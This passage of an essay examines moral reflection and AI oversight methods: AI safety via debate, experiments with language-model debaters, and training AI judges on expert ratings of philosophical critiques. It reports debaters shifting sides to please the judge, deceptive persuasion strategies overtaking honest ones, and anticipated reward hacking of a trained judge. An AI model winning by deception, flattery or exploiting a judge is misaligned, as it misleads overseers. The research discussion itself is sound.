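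Irikefe objects that the standard is too strict, because eyesight would fail it. An optician relies on their own eyes to test yours, and anyone who tested the optician's eyes did the same. Galileo's check on his telescope was also limited. He could compare its view of a tower with the tower itself, but he couldn't do the same for a mountain on the moon. Jonathan Weinberg and colleagues suggest a more realistic standard, that we can trust an instrument on new objects if it works on some that we can check and we understand enough about how it works to expect the same elsewhere. They doubted that philosophers could yet meet even this standard. Irikefe thinks philosophers can, as long as they stick to situations that could easily arise in the actual world, because we judge those with the same abilities that we use every day to tell whether someone knows something or has been cruel.

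Irikefe's best evidence comes from judgments about knowledge. Researchers gave people in 23 countries a story in which someone's belief is true only by luck, and between about 70% and 90% answered that the person did not really know it. This strong agreement counts against the suspicion that the judgment is a quirk of Western philosophers. But it shows only that the judgment is stable, and people everywhere could share the same error. Irikefe would allow the nuclear waste case, since governments do face such choices. If people in every country discounted the victims of the leak, we would learn that this judgment is stable too, but Street could still explain it without assuming that it is correct.

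### The same arguments in a different order

Reflection may not even lead to consistent answers. Suppose two people start with the same values. The first begins by hearing that a death is no less bad for being far away in space or time. She accepts that future people matter as much as people alive now, and comes to regard this as settled. Later she hears that, because there may be so many future people, giving them equal weight could require the living to make enormous sacrifices. She finds this uncomfortable but accepts it, as people sometimes must when they take a principle seriously.

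The second person hears about the sacrifices first. He decides that morality cannot demand so much, and that we owe most to the people we share our lives with. When he then hears the comparison between time and distance, he answers that both weaken the ties between people, so both can matter. Each of them has now heard every argument and reached a consistent view, and each can explain where the other went wrong.

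Rawls allowed that the course of reflection might affect which views a person ends up with, and that there might be no unique equilibrium even for one person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman in which the order and wording of cases influenced professional philosophers' judgments, and neither reflection nor expertise in the subject reduced the effect.

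How much this matters depends on what moral truth is. If realism is right, at least one of the two people is mistaken, though this doesn't reveal which. The problem is more serious if the truth is whatever a person would conclude after ideal reflection, because there may be no single conclusion that the person would reach. The order of arguments is only one of many choices about how to reflect. People might reflect alone or in company, for a year or a thousand years, with their present minds or improved ones, and they might give more weight to simple principles or to strong reactions to cases. Whoever designed a long reflection would have to make these choices before it began, and an adviser who chose which argument people heard first could influence the result without saying anything false.

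If we pick the procedure that people would approve of after careful thought, we still have to decide which careful thought counts. The two people above would probably each approve of the order in which they heard the arguments, since it led to what they now believe. Someone whose values had been changed by manipulation might also approve of the manipulation. If we instead follow the procedure that people prefer now, their preferences may conflict, and they may be mistaken about which procedure would serve them best. Adding more time or checking does not obviously help, because whatever limit we set, a longer reflection might have reversed the result.

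There would be less to worry about if many different procedures led to the same answers, and perhaps they would. It seems unlikely that careful reflection would often lead people to want to kill at random, and partial agreement of this kind could be enough for many decisions. But this is a guess about how people would behave in conditions that nobody has created.

### Mistakes that nearly every account recognises

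Some errors in moral thinking are errors on almost any of these views. The person who accepted a 1% discount and also refused to trade 19 future deaths for one present death had contradictory commitments. A realist will say that the two cannot both be true, a constructivist that the person's values are not yet consistent, and an expressivist that the person's plans cannot be carried out together. Even an error theorist can point out that a 1% discount implies the trade the person refuses to make. As with Arrhenius's theorems, the contradiction does not show which commitment to give up, but an argument that persuades listeners only because they overlook the contradiction does not persuade them on its merits.

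Moral views can also rest on false factual premises. Many people discount future deaths because they assume that, with better medicine, fewer of those exposed to the waste will die. Better medicine would change the number of deaths, which our example stipulated, but not how much each one matters. Others borrow the discount rate from finance, where a sum invested today grows. Money set aside now might pay for more safety later, but only if somebody sets it aside. People who learn that their view depended on a mistake like this usually want to reconsider it, whatever they think about the nature of morality.

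The third kind of error is a change of mind that people would disown if they knew what had caused it. Suppose researchers give two large, randomly chosen groups the same arguments about equal weight in opposite orders, and 60% of one group accept it but only 40% of the other. Then at least 20% of people would give a different answer if they had heard the arguments in the other order. If there is one correct answer, those people would get it wrong in one of the two orders. The researchers can establish this without knowing the correct answer. Most participants would probably also agree that the order should make no difference, in which case some of their opinions fail their own standards.

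Yeo prefers this kind of evidence to stories about our evolutionary past. Yeo notes, for example, that people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to moderate and high ones when making decisions, which may distort their intuitions about risky ways of helping others. A government that could reduce the chance of a leak but not eliminate it would face that kind of choice.

Testing a belief by whether the person would disown its cause can give the wrong result. A person may reject a true belief on learning that it came from their parents, even though their parents were right. Skilled manipulation might leave someone pleased to have been manipulated, so their answer may depend on whether we ask before or after. And if realism is correct, a belief can pass all three tests and still be false, because a person may reason consistently from accurate facts and approve of everything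 that influenced them, but have started with the wrong values.

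## AI debate, with an answer key and without one

People often fail to notice that their views contradict each other or depend on a factual error, but an opponent who wants to win has a reason to point it out. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed using this incentive to get true answers from AI systems that are more capable than the people questioning them.

### The debate game

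In AI debate, two AI systems answer the same question. Nobody assigns them sides, so they can give the same answer. They take turns making short statements, and a human judge then decides which said the most true and useful things. A developer would train a model by having copies of it debate each other many times and rewarding the winner. The proposal depends on lying in a debate being harder than refuting a lie. If it is, a model trained to win should learn to be honest.

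Irving and colleagues give the example of a judge who asks where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express passport service takes only two weeks. The judge might have changed their mind after each statement, so the debate should continue until neither side expects another statement to make a difference.

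In theory, debate lets a judge settle questions that are too big to check directly. Suppose Alice claims there are 26 prime numbers up to 100, because she has wrongly included 91. She has to say how many there are in each half of the range, and Bob chooses which half to dispute. She says 15 up to 50, which is right, and 11 from 51 to 100, which is one too many. Bob disputes the second half, Alice divides it again, and after at most seven rounds they are arguing only about 91. The judge finds that 91 is divisible by 7, so Bob wins. If Alice had given the correct total of 25, she could have defended whichever half Bob chose. For a billion numbers, the debate would take about 30 rounds, and the judge would still have to test only one number.

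This works because the debate ends with something the judge can check. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes how a debate eventually narrows to an easily verifiable claim. Irving and colleagues point out that it is useless to debate how a coin landed if nobody reveals the coin. They also thought that someone could trust debate to establish whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, but still doubt that it works for complex moral questions, where people may cling to mistaken feelings. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) left open whether lying is harder than telling the truth when statements are difficult to fact-check.

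### Stories that the judge could not read

The best-known test of debate between language models comes from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, by Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024). The debaters read a science fiction story of several thousand words and argued about a question with two possible answers. The judge never saw the story, but the debaters could quote from it, and software marked each quotation as verified only if it matched the text exactly. For comparison, some judges questioned a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time, and others saw only the question and the two answers.

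| Help the judge received | Correct answers, human judges | Correct answers, AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| A single adviser | 78% | 54% |
| A debate | 88% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive without training them for it. For each turn, a model wrote up to 16 versions of its argument, and another model, which like the judge had not read the story, selected the one most likely to convince a judge. In debates, this made AI judges more accurate, because the models improved more at defending true answers than false ones. Judges became less accurate when a more persuasive model advised them alone, with no opponent to reply. Arnesen, Rein and Michael later found that training models to win debates also improved judges' accuracy.

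When human judges got a debate wrong, it was usually because the debater with the right answer had argued badly, often by choosing poor quotations. The verified quotations kept the other debater from inventing a different story in which the wrong answer was right. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without such evidence the judge could not detect the invention. They also used only questions on which every reader with enough time had chosen the same answer and called it unambiguous, a test few moral questions would pass.

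In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) selected whole strategies on the same kind of reading questions. They wrote instructions for debaters in seven styles, including rational argument, emotional appeal and deception. They held tournaments, discarded the worse half of the instructions, and had a model write variations on the rest. In one version, strategies survived by winning debates, and in the other by helping the judge find the right answer. The strategies selected for winning did at least as well on new questions as those selected for truth, and their accuracy fell less between the practice questions and the new ones.

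That is encouraging, but in one run with 20 rounds of selection, the rational strategies led until deceptive ones overtook them in the last two rounds. Researchers without an answer key would not be able to tell whether such a change had made the judge less accurate.

### Debates about disputed facts

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on judges who already had views on the subject, unlike the judges in the story experiments, who had no reason to prefer either answer. The claims were about COVID-19, such as that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. Half of the 68 judges shared the mainstream scientific view of the pandemic, and half were sceptical of it. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63% to 70%. With a single adviser, who was again wrong half the time, accuracy went from 61% to 60%.

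The benefit was clearest for the mainstream judges, and came almost entirely from their keeping answers that were already right. They switched from a wrong answer to a right one in about 15% of sessions, whether they heard a debate or a single adviser. But they switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 23% of sessions with an adviser and 9% of debates. Sceptical judges also became more accurate after debates, going from 62% to 69%, but they improved with a single adviser too, and the difference between the methods could be due to chance.

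Protecting right answers is useful if most people already have them. On a moral question that most people get wrong, a debate would have to change their minds, and the results for that are less impressive. Among judges of both kinds who were strongly confident in a wrong answer, a third moved to the right one after a debate, compared with 42% with a single adviser, although that difference could be due to chance.

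### Errors that nobody can find

Debate can fail even on factual questions if neither side can locate a mistake. The AI safety researcher Beth Barnes described this in 2020 as the problem of obfuscated arguments. In the counting game, suppose Bob knows that Alice's total is wrong but cannot count the primes in either half of the range, so he has to guess which half to dispute. If there is one mistake among a billion numbers, he has to guess correctly about 30 times in a row, and the chance of that is about one in a billion. A dishonest debater can win with an argument so long that nobody can find its flaw.

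Bob could avoid guessing by counting all the primes himself, but each extra round of debate doubles the amount of counting. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) design versions of the game that an honest debater can win with a manageable amount of computation, even against a dishonest debater that uses far more. In 2025 the same researchers proposed another version aimed at obfuscated arguments.

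Critics of the argument for a huge population of barely happy people are in a position like Bob's. Many of them are sure that one of its steps is false, but they disagree about which. A judge who watched them fail to refute any step could not tell whether the argument had a well-hidden flaw or its conclusion was true.

### Debates about right and wrong

Suppose Alice and Bob are debating how much weight to give deaths that nuclear waste would cause in 300 years. Alice gives them the same weight as deaths today, while Bob discounts them by 1% a year. Alice points out that Bob would have to let 19 people die then to save one person now. Bob can't dispute the arithmetic, so he accepts the result and says it is less shocking than it sounds. They have narrowed their disagreement to a single point, as the method requires, but the judge has no quotation to verify and no number to test for factors,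 and can only consult their own reaction.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) held debates of this kind in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. They started with 300 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. To find out what four language models believed, they put every question to each model five times, then reworded it and asked again. They dropped any question that a model answered inconsistently after the rewording, which left 145. The four models then debated one another, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose the winners.

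All four models were more persuasive when they defended what they believed. Carro and colleagues conclude that this supports the central claim behind AI debate, that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They define lying as arguing for something you believe to be false, even if it is true.

On that definition, the result shows at most that sincere debaters have an advantage. That advantage helps the judge reach the truth only if the debaters' beliefs are mostly true. Nobody can check whether it does, because these questions have no answer key from which to calculate the judge's accuracy.

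The advantage may not come from better arguments either. The judge tended to choose the same side of a question no matter which models were debating. On average, its more frequent choice received 78% of the verdicts when it heard single advisers, 86% when debaters took turns, and 85% when they spoke simultaneously. Tossing a coin would give about 64%, 61% and 58%. These figures are above 50% because the more frequent choice always gets at least half the verdicts. Carro and colleagues suspect that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial part, but they did not measure those beliefs.

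Suppose the judge ignores the arguments and picks the side it already prefers 85% of the time, and a debater shares the judge's preference on 80% of the questions. When the debater defends its own beliefs, it wins

0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 71%

of its debates. When it argues against them, it wins 29%. This looks like a large advantage for sincerity, although the quality of the arguments made no difference. Language models learn from much the same text, so they could easily agree this often, especially on questions that remained because every model answered them consistently.

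A judge who always recognised the right answer would also be consistent. Khan and colleagues could have told such a judge from a stubborn one by checking the answer key. Moral questions have no answer key, but researchers could at least use judges who start with opposite opinions. If the same side usually won with both kinds of judge, the arguments would probably be having some effect, though the winning side might still be wrong.

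Another finding fits the suspicion that the judge was voting for conclusions rather than arguments. Carro and colleagues gave a different model, GPT-5-chat, pairs of arguments that one model had written for opposite sides of the same question. GPT-5-chat usually rated the argument against the writer's own belief as clearer and more relevant. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes more effort and may produce more elaborate arguments, though they doubt that what holds for people also holds for AI. But if the judge mostly chose the conclusion it already preferred, it isn't surprising that better arguments lost. GPT-5-chat may have had its own biases, so its ratings don't settle which arguments were better.

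The models also tended to side with the judge. In some debates, they could choose which side to defend after reading a description of a judge who was likely to disagree with them. For example, a model that put duty before revenge might be told that the judge was a vindictive person who favoured vigilante justice. The models often switched to the side they expected the judge to favour, but rarely switched without a description. The real judge had no such personality and was instructed to be objective. Irving and colleagues had hoped that debaters who were free to choose would both argue for the truth. These models had not been trained on debates, but training that rewards winning would presumably strengthen this tendency, unless debaters often won by changing the judge's mind.

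One fault was visible without an answer key. When debaters took turns, the second speaker won more often than chance would explain in nearly every pairing of models. Speaking order has no bearing on which side is right, so some debaters must have lost because they spoke first. Having both debaters make their statements at the same time removes this advantage, and researchers can confirm this without knowing any of the answers.

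### Debaters who come to believe their side

Human debaters also do better when they believe what they are saying, but their beliefs can come from the side they are on. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) studied 473 people at four international debating competitions. The organisers announced a motion, such as one regretting free movement within the European Union, randomly assigned each team a side, and gave the debaters 15 minutes to prepare. Just before and just after the debate, the debaters estimated the probability that various factual claims related to the motion were true. More accurate estimates gave them a better chance of winning a cash prize.

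Before the competition, people who would later argue for and against a motion had the same beliefs about the facts. After 15 minutes of preparation, each side had become more inclined to believe the claims that helped its case, creating a gap of 7 percentage points. After an hour of debate the gap was 5 points, a drop that could be due to chance. Most of the effect remained the next day. Offering some people a prize ten times larger made no clear difference.

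The debaters also became more confident that their side of the motion had the stronger case, and predicted that other teams arguing the same side would win. To measure something closer to values, the researchers asked them to divide money between a neutral charity and one that supported a side of the motion. The effect on these donations was much smaller, and was statistically significant after the debate but not before.

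In the online competitions, debaters could list an average of 3.5 arguments for the other side after the debate, up from 2.8 before it. The debates also reduced disagreement about the facts between left-wing and right-wing participants, from about 5 percentage points to 1. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that this happened because many people were arguing against their own politics, so the debate reinforced their assigned positions rather than their political views.

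Debaters whose beliefs matched their assigned side got higher scores from the competition's judges. This resembles the result with language models, and it shows why sincerity is weak evidence of truth. Someone assigned a side by coin toss can come to believe in it through 15 minutes of preparation, and that belief may make them more convincing.

The competitions do not show that AI debate would fail, because that method needs only the judge to learn the truth, even if the debaters still disagree. In a long reflection, though, the people arguing would also decide. Someone who had spent years defending a moral theory would have had much longer than 15 minutes to persuade themselves of it, and would usually have chosen their side.

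### When wanting the truth helps

*Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* (Handfield, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) uses a mathematical model to show that debaters who care more about the truth do not always reach it more often. In the model, two people debate several propositions, each of which is true or false. With three propositions, there are eight possible combinations of answers, one of which is correct. Each person starts with a combination chosen at random.

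An argument rules out combinations. "If *p*, then *q*" rules out every combination in which *p* is true and *q* is false. People whose own combination has gone move to the nearest one that remains, changing as few answers as possible. They want to end up with true beliefs, but they dislike changing their minds, so each person's payoff is

*wv* − *d*

where *v* is the number of true beliefs they hold at the end, *d* is the number of times they changed an answer, and *w* is how much they care about truth. If *w* is 3, a new true belief is worth up to three changes of mind.

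When *w* is low, both people refuse to debate, and on average half their beliefs are true, the same as at the start. When *w* is high and the debate is short, both do best by arguing from things they believe to a conclusion they reject. Such an argument shows that a person's beliefs cannot all be true and forces that person to change position. If both do this and reason without mistakes, false combinations of beliefs disappear about as quickly as the model allows.

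In longer debates, one debater is tempted to leave ruling out false combinations to the other. That debater can use gentler arguments that are less likely to disturb their own views, and still benefit from what their opponent finds out. The pair ends up somewhat less accurate than if both had worked equally hard.

A modest increase in how much two debaters care about truth can leave both with fewer true beliefs. This happens in the range between pairs who refuse to debate and pairs who debate productively. In this range neither person has a single best strategy, so both choose at random, as people do in rock, paper, scissors. This is stable only if each leaves the other with no reason to prefer one strategy over another. When one person comes to care more about truth, the strategies that lead them to it become more attractive, so the other has to obstruct those strategies more often to restore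 the balance. A large enough increase in how much both care takes them out of this range.

All of this assumes that people accept only arguments that don't rule out the correct combination. Handfield and colleagues also let them accept some invalid arguments, which can rule it out. In the model, people can't recover the truth after that, and further argument can lead them further away from it. When people make such errors, long, vigorous debates leave them with less accurate views than debates that reach a stalemate, and many participants would do better to refuse to debate at all.

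For moral questions, nobody knows how often people accept an argument that rules out the truth, assuming there is one. Thousands of years of reflection would give people time to eliminate most false views if such mistakes are rare, but the extra time could do harm if they are common. Unlike the people in the model, real philosophers can reopen a question they once considered closed, but they would need some sign that they had closed it wrongly.

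## Training AI on experts' ratings of philosophical arguments

When language models debated moral dilemmas, the judge seemed to vote mostly for conclusions it already preferred. One possible remedy is to ask judges to rate arguments instead of conclusions. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, collected short texts that each defend a position on a question with no answer key, paired them with critiques, and graded the critiques by hand. A grader can assess how much a particular objection weakens a particular defence of utilitarianism without deciding whether utilitarianism is true.

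Suppose one critic of utilitarianism describes cases in which our judgment of an act seems to depend on more than its consequences. Another points out that the theory has problems when amounts of wellbeing are infinite. Utilitarians and their opponents could agree that the first objection is more central and that the second is harder to dispute. They could also agree that the second hardly matters to a defence of utilitarianism that is explicitly about finite cases. Cooper and colleagues say their approach is hard to justify theoretically. Their evidence for it is that philosophers have settled few of their big debates, but people on both sides often recognise the same arguments as important.

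They hope to make AI better at helping people with such questions, including those about the risks of AI. In *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning*, williawa (2026) objects that current AI systems are safe in large part because they are weak at this kind of reasoning.

### What the grades measure

Each critique gets seven grades between 0 and 1. One grade, centrality, is how much of the position would collapse if the claims under attack were false. Another, strength, is how far the critique refutes those claims. Multiplying the two gives the share of a reader's confidence that the critique should remove. If both are 0.5, a reader who was fully convinced of the position should end up 75% convinced.

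For example, a position might be that *Z* is true if either *X* or *Y* is, and that *X* and *Y* each have an independent 50% chance of being true. This makes *Z* 75% likely. Without *X* it would be 50% likely, a drop of one third, so a critique that attacks only *X* has a centrality of about 1/3.

The other grades cover correctness (how much of what the critique says is true), clarity, "dead weight" (material that contributes nothing), whether the critique sticks to a single issue, and its overall quality. The overall grade starts from centrality times strength, and raters adjust it for things like insight and errors.

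Several of the rules exclude things that often persuade people. A confident tone adds nothing to a critique's strength, and neither does an appeal to authority, such as the remark that most philosophers reject a view. But when a critique claims that a verdict is intuitive, raters combine their own reaction with a guess about what the average person would find intuitive, so the claim's grade depends partly on how persuasive people find it.

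### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

Many philosophers hold that statements about what is the case never entail a statement about what ought to be. One of the positions in the dataset is an argument that they do:

- "Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline" is one of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs.
- All of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true.
- Therefore, Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The conclusion follows, and both premises look like plain descriptions. One describes what a person believes, and the other describes whether her beliefs are true.

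According to one critique, the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters gave this critique overall grades of 0, 0 and 0.05. The objection fails because the premise only reports a belief, and a report that Aunt Dahlia believes the Moon is made of cheese implies nothing about what the Moon is made of.

Another critique is that the "ought" is in the second premise. If all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, then whenever she believes that someone ought to do something, they ought to do it, and that is a moral claim. The same raters gave this critique 0.95, 1 and 1. They gave both critiques full marks for centrality, since either would defeat the argument if it worked, but scored them differently on strength and correctness.

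Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, rated the worthless critique 0.9 and called it a "focused, devastating critique". The critique sounds like a familiar and sensible objection, and the model accepted it without checking it against the first premise.

A stubborn defender of the argument could reply to the good critique that the second premise perhaps isn't a moral claim in itself, since it would have no moral content if Aunt Dahlia had beliefs only about the weather. But even this defender could agree that the first critique doesn't undermine the argument. That is nearly a matter of logic, so people can agree about it without agreeing on any question of value.

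### Fifty-two critiques and three lasting disagreements

To find out how much raters agree, Cooper and colleagues had four people grade the same 52 critiques, covering 19 positions. Two more people graded 43 and 23 of them. Everyone first graded without seeing the others' grades. They then discussed their differences in writing and in two meetings totaling seven or eight hours. They were supposed to change a grade only because of a point about the critique itself, not just because others disagreed.

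The researchers measured the distance between two sets of grades as a weighted average of the gaps, with 0 meaning identical grades. Individual raters' first grades were between 0.08 and 0.13 from the group's final average, and their final grades were 0.06 or 0.07 from it. GPT-5, the best model at the time, was 0.17 from it. Many of the large early disagreements arose because raters had read a text differently. After discussion, nearly all the large disagreements had shrunk to 0.3 or less. In one case, raters who held opposite views about a critique's conclusion came to agree closely on how strong the critique was.

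Three disagreements stayed large. One was about how to interpret a text. Another was about a critique of the position that poverty doesn't reduce people's freedom, only their ability to use it, because only active interference by others makes a person unfree. According to the critique, someone born without legs is in the same situation as someone whose government removed their legs at birth, so it would be odd to call only one of them free to walk. The raters gave the critique overall grades of 0.35, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78 because they disagreed about how compelling the comparison was.

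The last concerned a proposal to make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, if necessary by relocating households and compensating them. The critique was that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. Grades ranged from 0.13 to 0.70. The raters disagreed about how much someone making the proposal would already have taken this point into account.

Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that people's reactions to examples like the one about legs often correlate with the conclusions they accept. They found that this caused much less disagreement than differences of interpretation did. Clearer writing can remove many differences of interpretation, but it can't settle whether the two people without legs are equally free, and much of moral philosophy consists of questions like that.

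### Did the discussion make the grades more accurate?

Seven hours of discussion could bring grades closer together because people point out things that others have missed, or because the most convincing people persuade the rest. The distances between grades would shrink in both cases.

Emery Cooper rechecked most of her grades before the discussion and before seeing anyone else's. This reduced the distance between her grades and the eventual group average from 0.123 to 0.077. Most of her movement toward the group came before anyone in it could persuade her, which suggests that the raters were not simply persuading one another. Much of the early disagreement was probably due to haste. The evidence is limited because it concerns one person, whose own final grades are part of the average. She also compared her grades with those of AI models, though she felt that this added little to the recheck.

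Even if the discussion did correct oversights, it could not correct an error that all the raters shared. Cooper graded 946 of the dataset's 951 critiques, and the next most active rater graded 211, so for most critiques "the experts' rating" is one careful person's opinion. Several people in the small group of raters research the same subjects and work together. If they all underrated appeals to tradition, for example, they could discuss the critiques at length without noticing. A shared bias would make agreement easier, as it would for the panels of forecasters who predict one another.

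Cooper and colleagues accept that other raters might have produced different results. Researchers could test this by recruiting two groups with very different outlooks, such as utilitarians and Catholic moral theologians, and having them grade and discuss the same critiques separately. If both groups settled on the same grades, persuasion within each group would be a poor explanation for the agreement. Both could still be wrong, but only through an error that utilitarians and Catholic theologians share. If they agreed about Aunt Dahlia but disagreed about the person without legs, we would know more about which grades to rely on.

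### How well models reproduce the grades

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger version of the dataset, with 1,461 arguments against 560 positions. Cooper graded all but 16 of the arguments. Epoch AI, a research group that publishes the results, explains that a model's score is the correlation between its overall grades and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Human grades are noisy, so even an ideal judge would not match them perfectly. The researchers estimate from the agreement between raters that the highest realistic correlation is about 0.85.

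This score makes up 60% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index. A test of logical consistency makes up 20%, and a set of multiple-choice questions in decision theory the other 20%. In the consistency test, researchers might ask a model how likely *A* is, and ask another copy how likely it is that *A* and *B* are both true. The second answer should never be higher. Since a model could in principle get 100 on each of these two tests, the estimated ceiling for the whole index is

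0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91

In August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the top score, 73.6, with a margin of error of about 2 points. Scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that the best models will start to approach the limit on the rated arguments around mid-2027.

A model's score on the index would fall if it noticed a real flaw that every rater had missed and graded accordingly, and this problem will grow as models improve. Among models with scores near the maximum, the index therefore can't distinguish one with slightly worse judgment than the raters from one with better judgment. The consistency test doesn't have this problem, because giving *A* and *B* together a higher probability than *A* alone is a mistake no matter who is judging, though a consistent model can still be wrong.

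It is less clear whether models judge arguments better when they reason for longer. In 2025, Cooper and colleagues tested models with and without the extended "thinking" that some can do before answering. They compared the models' preferences with a human's grades on pairs of critiques of the same position. If a model preferred a critique that the human had graded 0.2 to one graded 0.9, the error for that pair was 0.7. Random grades gave an average error of 0.173. Thinking lowered Claude Opus 4.1's error only from 0.090 to 0.086, and raised Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112. The researchers guessed that developers train thinking mainly on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to verify, and that the skill doesn't carry over to philosophy.

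A small comparison from 2026 looks more favourable to reasoning. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports that reasoning lowered Claude Opus 4.8's error from 0.065 to 0.050, or by nearly a quarter. Without reasoning, the model gave a number straight away, whereas the 2025 prompt asked even the models without extended thinking to reason step by step before giving a grade. The 2026 result therefore shows that some reasoning helps a strong model, but not that long thinking helps more than a few written paragraphs.

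### A judge trained on the grades

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, from August 2026, also reports an attempt to teach the raters' judgment to a smaller model, Qwen 3.6-27B. The researchers trained it to respond to a critique with a single digit from 0 to 9, close to the human grade, and then tested it on critiques left out of the training. The table shows the results from one of these tests for critiques that the human expert had considered almost worthless (a grade of 0.1 or less).

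| Worthless critiques | Number | Average score before training | Scored 0.9 or more before training | Scored 0.9 or more after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| Human-written | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

Training also made the judge better at ranking critiques, which it could not have achieved by marking everything down. Marking everything down would explain only why it stopped giving high scores to worthless critiques. The trained judge closed about half the gap between the untrained model and Claude Opus 4.8. In one test with longer training, its ranking error fell from 0.111 to 0.053, although it had learned from only 262 critiques.

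The untrained model may have mistaken fluent, confident prose for good argument. The difference between the rows may also come partly from how researchers built the dataset. They used AI judges to choose which model-written critiques to include, which favoured critiques that such judges tend to overrate.

The trained judge might have learned a shortcut, such as distrusting anything that sounds like a chatbot. The researchers tested this by rewording the critiques, and the improvement remained. Results on Mandarin translations were mixed, and the trained judge did worse than the untrained one in two of five tests. The researchers suspect that they stopped training too early. They tried longer training in only one test, and the judge's error on the translations fell from 0.084 to 0.055. It had already been ahead of the untrained judge in that test. A shortcut could still survive rewording.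 For example, if weak critiques often complained that a proposal was impractical, the judge could learn to mark down critiques that made this complaint, in any language.

The researchers suggest next using such a judge to train other models, by rewarding them for arguments that it scores highly. They expect a major challenge to be reward hacking, in which the models learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses instead of reasoning better. The judge gave none of 58 worthless critiques a high score, but that doesn't rule out its giving high scores to up to about 5% of such critiques. Suppose it does so for 1% of them and for all good critiques, and a model writes one good critique for every 99 worthless ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, 100 good critiques and 99 worthless ones would get high scores. Training on these would make both kinds more common, and if the worthless kind is easier to write, it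 could soon outnumber the good kind. The judge would still do well on the original test, which doesn't contain the worthless critiques that the model learned to write.

Developers also can't assume that a model that argues well will judge well. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2025) reports that older models often changed the minds of debate participants and audiences, but when these models evaluated dialogues, they agreed with people only at about the level of chance.

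### What philosophers' approval selects for

Michael Dickens argues that training AI to do philosophy in the obvious way, by having professional philosophers grade its arguments, would produce arguments that sound persuasive to philosophers, whether or not they were correct.

The best reply is that graders can look for particular faults instead of reporting whether an argument convinces them overall. For example, they can check whether a critic has misstated a premise or objected to a claim that isn't part of the position. The agreement test supports this reply, because raters with opposite views on a conclusion could still agree about how strong a critique was, and could explain most of their disagreements by pointing to something in the text.

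This reply works well for the critiques of Aunt Dahlia, but less well for the comparison between the two people without legs. Strength is supposed to measure how much a critique should lower the confidence of someone who found the position compelling. When a critique appeals to intuition, raters have little basis for judging its strength except how far it moves them or would move other people. Dickens's objection therefore holds for the strength grades of such critiques, and a model trained on the grades would learn which examples strike these raters as compelling.

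Even accurate ratings of individual arguments don't determine which conclusion is right. Two critiques that should each halve a reader's confidence in discounting future deaths would together reduce it to a quarter if they were independent. But if both rely on the same intuition, multiplying their effects counts that intuition twice. The number of strong critiques of a theory also depends on how hard people have looked for them, so a theory that faces few may have had less attention.

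Dickens sketches an alternative in which developers would penalise a model whenever people approved of a provably wrong argument it had made, so that its skill at persuading would count against it when it was wrong. Dickens doubts that this would work. The method would also require provably wrong arguments, and moral philosophy has few of them.

Philosophers' standards may also change while developers are training models to meet them. *A Failure of Expectation Calibration* (Weinberg 2026) describes a three-year study in which Yibo Meng and colleagues asked 16 philosophy scholars to assess anonymous answers to philosophical questions. As the scholars came to recognise AI's formal competence, they became stricter about what counted as genuinely philosophical thinking. Without an answer key, it is hard to tell whether they had learned from experience that formal competence is not enough or were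 reluctant to give a machine credit.

### The counterexample game

Philosophers often test a definition by looking for a case that it gets wrong. In Plato's *Republic*, Cephalus suggests that justice is returning what you owe, and Socrates asks about returning a weapon to a friend who has since gone mad. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had language models test definitions of 20 concepts this way, including friend, expert, lying and forgiving. A model proposed a counterexample to a simple definition, another copy of it or a different model repaired the definition, and the process began again.

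The first definition of a game was "an activity done for fun". A model offered the counterexample of a stressed professional poker player who doesn't enjoy playing. All five human raters (the two researchers and three philosophy graduate students) accepted it, as did the AI judge, Claude Opus 4.5. Later a model objected to a revised definition by describing children's make-believe with no fixed rules. Four of the five human raters denied that this was a game, but the AI judge accepted the counterexample. It argued partly that developmental psychologists and game theorists call make-believe a game, an appeal to authority that would have received no credit under the rules for grading critiques.

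On a sample of 60 counterexamples, the people accepted 32% on average and the AI judge accepted 60%. The AI judge accepted the counterexample and the person rejected it in 96 of the 108 cases where they disagreed. Training a model to satisfy this judge would reward many counterexamples that philosophers reject.

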